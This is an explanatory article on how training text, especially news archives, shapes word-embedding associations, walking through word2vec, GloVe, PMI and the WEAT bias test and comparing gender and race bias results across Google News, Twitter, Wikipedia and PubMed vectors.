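# How training text shapes the associations in embedding models: news archives, crisis language and other sources compared

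## How a word's vector is learned from the text around it

An embedding model turns words or passages into lists of numbers, called embeddings or vectors, so that a computer can compare their meanings by arithmetic. Search engines use vectors to find pages that answer a query in different words, and classifiers take them as input. Each vector usually has a few hundred numbers or more. The model learns these numbers from a large body of text, called the corpus, and a word's vector depends on which other words appear near it there. Two models of the same design can therefore associate the same word with quite different words if one learned from newspapers and the other from an encyclopedia.

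News is an unusual source for learning a language. Newspapers report wars, crashes and epidemics but skip most ordinary days, and their writers choose words to hold readers' attention. Vectors trained on news reflect some of this. It is harder to say how much, because some of what researchers find in the vectors comes from the learning algorithm or the way they measure, so we first need to understand how training works.

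The simplest kind of model is the static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same numbers in "river bank" as in "bank loan". Word2vec, GloVe and fastText all work this way. In a contextual embedding, such as those produced by Google's language model BERT, a word's vector changes with its sentence. Current text-embedding models give one vector to a whole sentence or passage. Researchers have largely moved on to these later kinds. *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen, 2026) reviewed 149 papers that introduced or improved embedding methods, and found that the odds of a paper dealing with contextual or sentence-level methods were 6.4 times as high after the release of GPT-3 as before. Social scientists still widely use static vectors to study particular archives. These vectors take little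 computing power to train, and the steps from text to vector are simple enough to follow by hand.

### Neighbours, counts and angles

According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. O'Connor's lecture *Word Embeddings (more)* (2025) illustrates this with a reader who doesn't know the words "ong choi" but finds them in sentences about sautéing with garlic, about rice, and about leaves with salty sauces. The reader has already read about spinach sautéed with garlic and chard with delicious leaves, and so would guess that ong choi is a leafy green.

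Software starts by counting which words appear near each other. It slides a window along the text, often covering two to ten words on either side of the current word, and records which words fall inside it together, or co-occur. The counts fill a square table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* that this table is the sum of smaller tables, one for each document, so deleting an article from the corpus means subtracting its counts. An editor's decision to print a story therefore affects the vectors by changing the counts.

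To compare two finished vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results (the dot product). The bottom line is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the cosine is 0. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change its cosine with any other vector, because the cosine depends only on direction.

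### Two ways to train: word2vec and GloVe

Word2vec never builds the table of counts. Its skip-gram method, which Mikolov and colleagues extended in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), goes through the text word by word and learns to predict each word's neighbours. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in the middle of the window and one for when it is a neighbour, or context. Predicting the right neighbour out of a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands would be slow, so the method swaps the task for an easier one, negative sampling. The program takes a true pair from the text, say "Norland" (an invented country) and "war". It then draws $k$ random words from the vocabulary and pairs each of them with "Norland" as well. The model has to tell the true pair from the fakes. Its estimate that a pair is true is

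$$\sigma(w\cdot c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot c}}$$

where $w$ is the word's vector and $c$ the context's. Each true pair pushes the dot product up a little and each fake pushes it down. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 fakes useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They also threw away many occurrences of very common words such as "the", which stand near almost everything and so carry little information.

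Their main training text was an internal Google collection of one billion words of news. The public Google News vectors, which came from the same program, were trained on about 100 billion words.

GloVe, by contrast, counts first and fits afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the observation that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. In their six-billion-word corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was only about a twelfth as probable. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. They wanted differences between vectors to reproduce such ratios, and this led them to the loss that training makes as small as possible:

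$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$, $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $\tilde w_j$ is the context vector of word $j$. The terms $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are single numbers, one for each word, which can account for how common the word is. The bracket is the gap between what the vectors predict and the logarithm of the actual count. The weight $f$ sets how much each gap matters. It is $(X_{ij}/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more, so a pair that occurs 200 times has full weight, a pair that occurs 10 times has a weight of about 0.18, and a pair that never occurs is left out.

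### What the vectors aim at

Both methods reward a word pair for turning up together more often than the frequency of the two words would lead one to expect. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, expresses this as a number:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The fraction is how often $x$ and $y$ occur together, divided by how often they would if they were independent. With base-2 logarithms, PMI rises by 1 each time this ratio doubles.

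Two invented corpora of 1,000,000 word pairs each illustrate how PMI depends on the source text. In the news corpus, "Norland" occurs in 1,000 pairs, "war" in 5,000, and both in 200. If the two words occurred independently, they would be expected together in 1,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 5 pairs. The actual count is 40 times that, so PMI = log₂(40) ≈ 5.3. In the encyclopedia, "Norland" also occurs in 1,000 pairs, but "war" occurs in only 2,000 and both in 10. The expected count is 2 and the actual count is 5 times that, so PMI = log₂(5) ≈ 2.3.

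The third row of the table tests whether the gap comes from the overall amount of war in the news, by doubling "war" throughout the news corpus, near Norland and near everything else. The fourth row instead adds 200 "war" pairs, all with Norland. In both cases the new pairs replace unrelated ones, so the total stays at a million.

| Corpus | "Norland" | "war" | Both | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
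|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2.3 |
| News | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 5 | 40 | 5.3 |
| News, "war" doubled throughout | 1,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 10 | 40 | 5.3 |
| News, 200 extra "war" pairs, all with Norland | 1,200 | 5,200 | 400 | 6.24 | 64 | 6.0 |

Doubling the word's frequency throughout the text doesn't change its PMI, because the expected count doubles along with the actual count. A much smaller increase concentrated in one place raises PMI by 0.7. So the gloominess of newspapers doesn't by itself mean that their vectors will tie any particular country to war. Crisis language (words for war, disaster, crime, disease, threat and emergency) creates an association when it appears more often with some names and topics than with others.

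*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) measures bias as the difference between a word's PMI with one set of terms and its PMI with another. The word's overall frequency cancels in the subtraction, leaving the logarithm of a ratio, the word's probability near the first set of terms divided by its probability near the second. In the paper's Wikipedia corpus, "nurse" was about 3.7 times as probable near words for women as near words for men, a figure that can be checked by counting.

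PMI would be a side issue if trained vectors had little to do with it. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that for skip-gram with negative sampling it is the target. Their argument is short. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times a word and a context occur together, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for their separate counts, and $|D|$ for the number of pairs in the corpus. During training the model sees the true pair $\#(w,c)$ times, and sees the same pair as a fake about $k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times. If every dot product could take whatever value suited it, the best estimate would match those odds, which happens when

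$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

with natural logarithms throughout. The method thus approximately factorises a table of PMI values, all shifted down by the same constant: it looks for two sets of short vectors whose products reproduce the table.

With five fake pairs for each true pair, "Norland" and "war" appear in training on the news corpus as a true pair 200 times and as a fake pair about 25 times. The odds are 8 to 1, so training pushes the dot product of their vectors toward log 8, or 2.1. In the encyclopedia, they appear as a true pair 10 times and as a fake pair about 10 times, so the target is zero. GloVe produces a similar result because, once the $b$ terms have absorbed the frequency of each word, the vectors fit PMI plus a constant.

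### How far the approximation holds

A few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a table with billions of cells, and Levy and Goldberg note that the vectors fit rare pairs less accurately than frequent ones. When trained on English Wikipedia with five fake pairs for each real one, skip-gram vectors of 100 numbers missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39 per cent, and vectors of 1,000 numbers missed it by 7 per cent.

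Newer theory describes which co-occurrence patterns survive compression into vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) treats word2vec-type models as learning the strongest broad patterns in a normalised co-occurrence table. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds that longer vectors keep progressively finer patterns. Each cell of the normalised table is $2(r-1)/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence. This is close to PMI when $r$ is near 1 but can never exceed 2. Norland's ratios of 40 and 5 become 1.90 and 1.33, where natural-log PMI would give 3.7 and 1.6. The order is the same and the doubling argument still holds, but the gap between news and encyclopedia is much narrower.

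A word's frequency also affects its vector, independently of context. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly shuffled the words in Wikipedia, which destroyed every context but kept every word's frequency. Frequent words still had vectors similar to one another. The rule that making "war" more frequent throughout a text changes nothing is therefore exact for PMI but only approximate for trained vectors.

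Training fits PMI, which describes a direct, or first-order, relation between a word and its neighbours. But researchers later measure the cosine between two word vectors, which mostly reflects whether the words share neighbours, a second-order relation. "Norland" can move closer to "war" even if the two words never share a sentence, as long as both often appear near "troops", "ceasefire" and "refugees". Karkada and colleagues showed a similar effect with the names of the months, which lie roughly on a circle in trained vectors. When they removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle survived at moderate vector lengths. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, which carry enough information to put the months back in order. They found that the same theory also predicts how such words are arranged in large text-embedding models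 and language models.

Shared neighbours let a model pick up an association from synonyms when the exact words rarely appear together, but they also make the association hard to trace to specific text. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) argues for using direct co-occurrence instead, which measured bias more accurately than vector similarity in its experiments. This difference matters for questions about news, because a count of "Norland" near "war" is evidence about actual sentences, while the cosine similarity of their vectors also reflects the neighbours the two words share.

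### Selection and framing

Editors and reporters can raise the count of "Norland" near "war" in two ways, through selection and framing. Selection is the choice of which events and people to report. A paper that runs the sentence "War has closed every school in northern Norland" but leaves out Norland's harvest, elections and football adds to the count by selection. Framing is the wording and emphasis that suggest how a reader should understand a reported matter. "Norland's parliament is at war over the school budget" also adds to the count, although it describes no fighting. "Norland's parliament disagrees about the school budget" would have reported the same event without adding to the count.

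The communication scholar Robert Entman treats both selection and emphasis as framing. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes his definition, in which to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...". He is concerned with which aspects of a subject a text emphasizes. Choosing which stories to cover is an earlier step, and it is worth a separate name because the evidence for it is different. Researchers can study story selection by comparing a newspaper's coverage with an independent record of events, while framing is better studied by comparing two accounts of the same event.

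Selection can also strengthen an association just by leaving topics out. Suppose the news corpus had covered the harvest and the football as well, so that "Norland" occurred in 4,000 pairs, still with 200 of them next to "war". Chance would then predict 20 such pairs, so the ratio would fall from 40 to 10 and PMI from 5.3 to 3.3, with the war reports unchanged. Every sentence in the original corpus may be true and soberly worded, but the association is strong because the paper left out other topics.

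Selection and framing both add to the same cell in the table of counts, the one for "Norland" and "war", and the total doesn't show how much came from each. An experiment that finds a country close to "war" in news-trained vectors therefore needs information from outside the vectors to separate the two effects.

### Putting a number on an association

For most studies the measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled on a psychological test. The Implicit Association Test asks people to sort words at speed and compares their reaction times when, say, flowers share a key with pleasant words and when they share one with unpleasant words. WEAT puts cosines in the place of reaction times. It needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets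 of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The association of a single word $w$ is its average closeness to the first attribute set minus its average closeness to the second:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size then compares the two target sets, in units of the standard deviation of $s$ over all the target words:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

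It runs from −2 to 2, where 0 means no difference. Let $X$ be the invented countries Norland and Estmark, $Y$ be the invented countries Sundia and Westria, $A$ be a set of crisis words, and $B$ be a set of calm words.

| Country | Mean cosine with crisis words | Mean cosine with calm words | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Estmark | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sundia | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
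| Westria | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The first pair averages 0.25 and the second 0.00. The sample standard deviation of the four values is 0.155, so $d$ = 0.25 / 0.155 = 1.6, which looks very large.

A high effect size means that the two sets separate cleanly, but the differences in cosine can still be tiny. If all four values of $s$ are divided by ten, $d$ is still 1.6, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. $d$ also stays at 1.6 if 0.10 is added to every value, as if a news corpus had moved all four countries equally towards crisis words. WEAT does not detect such a general shift, just as PMI did not reflect the doubling of "war". A researcher who wants to know whether news makes all countries look more dangerous therefore has to look at the values of $s$ themselves. To assess significance, the test reshuffles the target words into every possible pair of equal sets and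 counts how many of the reshuffled differences exceed the real one. Four countries allow only six such splits, which is far too few to rule out luck.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.50 for flowers versus insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, 1.41 for European-American versus African-American names with the same attributes, and 1.81 for male versus female names with career and family words. They reproduced every human result they tried, but they warn that these effect sizes can't be compared directly with those from human studies, because the "subjects" here are words.

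They also found that, for 50 occupations, the closeness of the occupation word to female rather than male words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of workers in that job in the United States in 2015. Valentini and colleagues repeated the exercise on Wikipedia and got 0.71 with skip-gram, 0.71 with GloVe and 0.69 with plain PMI, which suggests that most of this association is already in the co-occurrence counts before an embedding algorithm is applied. A high correlation shows that the vectors put occupations in roughly the right order, but they could still exaggerate every gap between men and women.

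An association can therefore be accurate and still be used in a prejudiced way. "Nurse" lies near "she" because most nurses are women, but a résumé-screening program that marks a man down for a nursing post because of this association treats him unfairly. Caliskan and colleagues distinguish between bias, which is any prior information, stereotyped bias, which comes from parts of culture known to lead to harm, and prejudice, which is acting on a stereotyped bias. Their result on names has no comparable basis in fact, since people with one name are no more or less pleasant than people with another. It is, however, consistent with how employers behaved in a field experiment they cite. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the name, and those with European-American names were 50 per cent more likely to lead to an interview.

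A country name's associations can be accurate, unfair in their effects, or both. The closeness of Norland's vector to that of "war" might match an independent count of the country's battles and still cause a lender's software to reject a baker from its peaceful south.

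## Google News vectors compared with vectors from Twitter, Wikipedia and biomedical text

The best-known embeddings trained on news articles are the Google News vectors, which Google made with word2vec and published. They consist of 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases. Developers could use them in a search engine or a classifier without collecting their own text. Other groups published similar vectors trained on tweets, Wikipedia, web pages and biomedical papers.

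Comparisons of these files give fairly consistent results about which associations the Google News vectors contain. It is much less clear whether the news text produced them, because the files differ in algorithm, size and date as well as in text. Most of the comparisons concern gender and race, because the standard word lists do, and few cover crisis language.

### Gender stereotypes in the Google News vectors

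Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction that runs from male to female, then measured how far each occupation word lies along it. "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist", "librarian" and "socialite" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege", "philosopher" and "captain" were at the male end. Ten American crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation is, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the words' positions.

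The paper's title comes from an analogy puzzle: given "man", "computer programmer" and "woman", the vectors return "homemaker" as the fourth word. A modified version of the puzzle starts from "she" and "he" alone. It searches for pairs of words $x$ and $y$ whose difference points the same way as the difference between "she" and "he", which means a high value of

$$\cos(\text{she}-\text{he},\;x-y)$$

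and it accepts only pairs that lie fairly close together, so that the two words belong to the same subject. Of the 150 pairs it produced, at least half of the crowd workers judged 72 to be appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 to be stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon" or "sewing" and "carpentry". The procedure always returns two different words, so it can never report that "surgeon" goes equally well with "she" and "he". The 29 pairs prove that the stereotypes are in the vectors, but they are a poor guide to how strong they are.

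The Google News vectors show gender bias, although Bolukbasi and colleagues remark that one might have hoped for little in text by professional journalists. GloVe vectors trained on a large web crawl also show it, and put the occupations in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Because the two sets of vectors differ in both text and algorithm, a difference in their results would be hard to interpret. Their agreement, however, suggests that neither the choice of news nor the choice of word2vec matters much for the order of the occupations.

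They also found a case where simply counting neighbouring words would mislead. "Male nurse" is several times as frequent as "female nurse", because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unexpected, so the counts would make nurses look male. In the vectors, "nurse" is still closer to "female", because a word's vector also reflects all the other neighbours it shares with other words. News articles disproportionately cover the unexpected, so this result is some reassurance that an embedding does not simply represent every reported oddity as typical.

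The shared neighbours can also reflect gender stereotypes. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues estimate that gender accounts for 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", although neither word refers to women by definition.

### How closely the vectors follow the workforce

An association between nurses and women in word vectors could reflect journalists' prejudice or the actual makeup of the workforce. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, checked the Google News vectors against United States workforce statistics. They measured how much nearer each occupation word lay to an average vector for women than to one for men, and compared this with women's share of the occupation in 2015. The r² was 0.499, so a linear fit to the workforce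 figures accounts for about half of the variation in the measure. The measure was close to zero for occupations with equal numbers of men and women.

An r² of 0.499 is a correlation of 0.71. Valentini and colleagues got the same correlation from skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, using a different list of occupations and a different measure, so news doesn't seem to be an especially good or bad record of who does which job.

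Where the vectors depart from the workforce figures, they mostly depart in the direction of popular stereotypes. For a smaller set of occupations, the crowd workers' stereotype ratings fitted the vectors better than women's actual share did, with an r² of 0.655 against 0.452. After Garg and colleagues adjusted both the vectors and the ratings for women's share, what remained of the two correlated at 0.81.

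Some departures seem to result more from what newspapers cover. The preprint of the study, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017), lists the occupations whose vectors differ most from what women's share of the jobs would predict. "Nurse", "housekeeper" and "librarian" are among those that lean too far towards women. "Secretary" tops the list of those that lean too far towards men, probably because newspapers write about defence secretaries and secretaries of state far more than about office staff. If so, the choice of what to cover was enough to move the word towards men, even if reporters described everyone fairly.

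Surnames may show the same thing. The occupational associations of Hispanic surnames in the Google News vectors matched the 2010 census with an r² of 0.279, but for Asian surnames r² was only 0.065. The three occupations closest to the Asian surnames, most of which were Chinese, were "professor", "official" and "secretary". Garg and colleagues think the professors and scientists on the list of closest occupations reflect the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority". "Official" and "secretary" seem more likely to come from reporting on foreign governments, which would explain why the list fits the American workforce so badly.

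Changes over time are better evidence that vectors record society, because the researchers could keep the algorithm the same. They used vectors made from American books and other texts for each decade from 1910 to 1990. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the occupations moved closer to words for women as women took up more of the jobs. They also made GloVe vectors from the *New York Times* of 1988 to 2005. Throughout that period, words for Islam were closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. Because the newspaper and the algorithm stayed the same, the growth very probably came from the text, but it could have come from the number of reports on attacks, their wording, or both.

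The results were much harder to interpret when the researchers compared vector files instead of years. In the preprint, which put women's share on a slightly different scale, the occupation test gave an r² of 0.462 for Google News, 0.127 for GloVe vectors from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and 0.085 for a GloVe file known as "Wikipedia". The higher figure for Google News does not establish that news is the more faithful record, because only the Google News vectors came from word2vec, and the "Wikipedia" vectors were also trained on newswire reports from the mid-1990s to 2011.

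The measure matters too. An r² of 0.127 is a correlation of 0.36. Caliskan and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90, also from GloVe vectors of web text, but they used a different list of occupations and a measure that scales each word's association by its spread. The gap between 0.36 and 0.90 is larger than most of the differences between corpora in this literature.

### Five gender tests on news, tweets and biomedical papers

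In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) made the most direct comparison of news with other sources. They ran five WEAT tests on skip-gram vectors from Google News, 400 million Twitter posts and PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers. The PubMed vectors come in two versions, with windows of 2 and 30 words. The fourth source was GAP, a small collection of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns, on which they trained their own vectors with fastText.

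Each test compares two lists of target words, such as career words and family words, by their closeness to 11 male and 11 female words. A positive effect size means the first list has a stronger male association than the second. The table gives the effect sizes, with p-values in brackets and significant results in bold.

| Test | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, window 2 | PubMed, window 30 | GAP |
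|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career vs family | **1.37** (0.001) | **1.31** (0.003) | −0.42 (0.795) | 0.67 (0.096) | **1.44** (0.002) |
| Maths vs arts | **1.02** (0.017) | 0.65 (0.104) | −1.40 (0.9996) | −1.20 (0.997) | 1.04 (0.096) |
| Science vs arts | **1.25** (0.004) | 0.74 (0.072) | −0.98 (0.980) | −0.37 (0.767) | 0.71 (0.143) |
| Intelligence vs appearance | **0.98** (0.0001) | 0.37 (0.100) | 0.18 (0.265) | 0.36 (0.085) | −0.64 (0.999) |
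| Strength vs weakness | **0.89** (0.006) | 0.20 (0.297) | 0.48 (0.097) | **0.72** (0.024) | **0.77** (0.002) |

The Google News vectors have a significant association in all five tests, and the Twitter vectors in only one. Chaloner and Maldonado expected a great deal of bias in both. They suggest that hashtags and unusual spellings split a word's occurrences on Twitter among many forms, which would weaken the associations of each form.

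Counting significant results exaggerates the contrast. The association in the career against family test is almost as strong on Twitter as in the news. The career, maths and science tests have only eight words in each list, and randomly reshuffling such lists gives effect sizes with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is larger than the 0.37 gap between news and Twitter in maths against arts. The last two tests have longer lists, with 25 and 15 words on each side, so their gaps of 0.61 and 0.69 are harder to attribute to the choice of words.

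To explain the result for news, Chaloner and Maldonado cite research showing that journalists mention family, personality and looks more often when covering prominent women, and focus on experience and achievements when covering men. This framing fits the result of the intelligence versus appearance test, where the association is much stronger in the news vectors than in the Twitter vectors. It explains the career versus family result less well, since that association is just as strong on Twitter.

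PubMed had the least gender bias in their reading, with no significant result at a window of 2 and one at a window of 30. The negative values complicate this because the test is one-sided. It counts only how often reshuffled lists lean further towards the expected stereotype than the real lists do. A p-value of 0.9996 means that nearly every reshuffle scored higher than the real lists, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant. In the PubMed vectors, maths words lean more towards women than arts words do. Biomedical text isn't neutral by this measure, though the reason may have little to do with mathematics. Three words on the test's lists are used differently in research papers, where "novel" usually means "new", "literature" means earlier studies, and "addition" appears mostly in the phrase "in addition".

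The two PubMed columns also show how much a training setting can matter. With the same corpus and algorithm, widening the window from 2 to 30 words raised all five effect sizes. The career against family effect size rose by 1.09, from −0.42 to 0.67, while Google News and Twitter differed by 0.06 on the same test. Widening the window shifts the associations from words with similar grammatical roles towards words on the same topic.

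GAP is too small for most of these tests. Its vocabulary has only 7,400 words, and many of the test words are missing:

| Test | Words missing from first list | Words missing from second list |
|---|---|---|
| Career vs family | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Maths vs arts | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Science vs arts | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Intelligence vs appearance | 21 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Strength vs weakness | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

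The maths test compares two maths words with seven arts words. Nine words can be split into groups of two and seven in only 36 ways, so even a strong association would be hard to show as statistically significant. The negative result for intelligence is based on four words for intelligence and seven for appearance. Only the test of career against family has nearly complete word lists. Its effect size is 1.44 even though the passages mention men and women equally often, because equal numbers of "he" and "she" do not balance the words around them.

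Because fixed lists suit some corpora better than others, Chaloner and Maldonado also looked for gendered words in each file's own vocabulary. They grouped words with similar vectors into clusters and picked the most male and most female words in each. One Google News cluster had steaks and cheeseburgers on the male side and cupcakes and brownies on the female side. The average effect size was 1.89 for Google News, 1.87 for Twitter and 1.88 for PubMed. The method selects words for their gender association and then tests that same association, so high values are almost guaranteed. The values are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the corpora, but they make it doubtful that PubMed is free of gendered language.

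### Changing the text and the algorithm separately

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, first kept the algorithm fixed and compared GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and tweets. They then kept the text fixed and compared several algorithms on Wikipedia, including fastText, which also uses parts of words, and CBOW, the other word2vec method, which predicts a word from its neighbours. The Wikipedia GloVe vectors are in both comparisons. The table shows six of their ten WEAT tests.

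| Test | Wikipedia, CBOW | Wikipedia, fastText | Wikipedia, GloVe | Common Crawl, GloVe | Tweets, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Instruments vs weapons, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| European-American vs African-American names, pleasant vs unpleasant | −0.28 | −0.09 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
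| Male vs female names, career vs family | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Maths vs arts, male vs female | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Science vs arts, male vs female | 0.39 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The Twitter vectors have the lowest values of the three GloVe sets in all ten tests. This supports the low Twitter scores that Chaloner and Maldonado found, because all three sets here come from the same algorithm. But two of the tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, involve no social prejudice, so the Twitter vectors seem to carry weaker associations of every kind. A low score for gender may reflect hashtags, short messages and loose spelling more than the opinions of the people who wrote the tweets.

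This comparison includes no news corpus, so it can't show directly whether news is worse than an encyclopedia. The two 2019 studies together give a rough answer, though their word lists are similar rather than identical. Google News scored 1.02 for maths against arts and 1.25 for science against arts. The Wikipedia vectors scored between 1.16 and 1.30 for maths, and about 1.3 for science with GloVe and fastText. On these two tests, news looks similar to Wikipedia, while Twitter and PubMed differ from both.

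In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the result of the test on European-American and African-American names rises from −0.28 with CBOW to 1.16 with GloVe. Two other tests on such names rise from −0.35 to 1.36 and from −0.36 to 1.40. Researchers would therefore find a strong racial association in Wikipedia if they used only GloVe, but no significant one if they used only CBOW. The result for career against family, however, is between 1.75 and 1.83 with all three algorithms. Because the algorithm's effect varies by association, researchers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

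Lauscher and Glavaš suspect that differences in how the algorithms process words are responsible, such as fastText's use of word parts. They ruled out the choice of distance measure as an explanation, because cosine similarity and straight-line distance gave nearly identical results for all ten tests.

### More ready-made files

In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2020) examined seven popular word-vector files. He took 3,623 English words that a sentiment dictionary classes as positive or negative, and checked whether the positive ones leaned towards one end of an axis, such as the axis from male to female. Positive words leaned towards women in most of the files, but the GloVe file from Twitter had no overall gender lean. Negative words leaned towards first names common among African Americans in most files, and mildly to moderately towards Muslims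 as opposed to Christians.

Positive words lean towards women, which is consistent with the WEAT results because praise can be stereotyped too. A word for women can be close to "beautiful" and "caring" but far from "executive".

Results from the seven files correlated at 0.77 on average, so the Google News vectors have much the same pattern of associations as the rest. The files are not fully independent, because two of the other six, both built partly from Wikipedia, also draw on news. Even so, this much agreement would be surprising if most of these associations were peculiar to journalism.

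Rozado also tested how well each file captures ordinary word meanings. The Twitter file averaged 0.36 on nine tests of similarity and analogy, while the other six scored between 0.47 and 0.58. A lack of text doesn't explain the Twitter file's low score, because it was trained on 27 billion words, more than four times as many as the GloVe file from Wikipedia and newswire. The low score fits the weak results for flowers and weapons that Lauscher and Glavaš found in vectors trained on tweets.

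Google tested its own models in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters* (Packer, Halpern and colleagues, 2018). The comparison covered the Google News vectors, GloVe, two small word-embedding models called nnlm and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which gives one vector to a whole sentence. All five had the expected associations for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. In the tests on people, only some models reproduced the common human biases.

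Packer and colleagues then tested how such a difference affects a practical task. They trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, giving each classifier the same reviews but a different embedding. They then added "reviewed by" and a name to the end of 100 short reviews. The average score changed with the name, by an amount that depended on the embedding. They used a control classifier with no pretrained embedding to confirm that the effect of the names came from the embeddings and not from the film reviews. The experiment isolates the effect of the embedding as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the training text from that of the algorithm, because the two changed together.

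In *A Comparative Study on Word Embeddings in Social NLP Tasks*, Elsafoury, Wilson and Ramzan (2022) found that social-media vectors ranked as the most biased on most of their measures, which sounds like the opposite of what the 2019 studies concluded. They compared five vector files using four measures. Besides WEAT, they used RNSB, which trains a classifier on positive and negative words and applies it to words for groups of people; RND, the difference in distance that Garg and colleagues used; and ECT, originally a check on how well a correction had removed bias. The table gives the gender rank first and the race rank second, where 5 is the most biased.

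| Source of vectors | Algorithm | WEAT | RNSB | RND | ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | word2vec | 4 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Wikipedia | GloVe | 5 / 5 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 1 |
| Twitter | GloVe | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Urban Dictionary (user-written slang definitions) | fastText | 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| 4chan and 8chan (loosely moderated forums) | CBOW | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 |

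The disagreement with the 2019 results is smaller than it appears. The social-media vectors that rank as most biased come from the 4chan and 8chan forums and Urban Dictionary, which the earlier studies did not include. Twitter is not the most biased on any measure. For gender, Google News is more biased than Twitter on WEAT and ECT and less biased on the other two measures.

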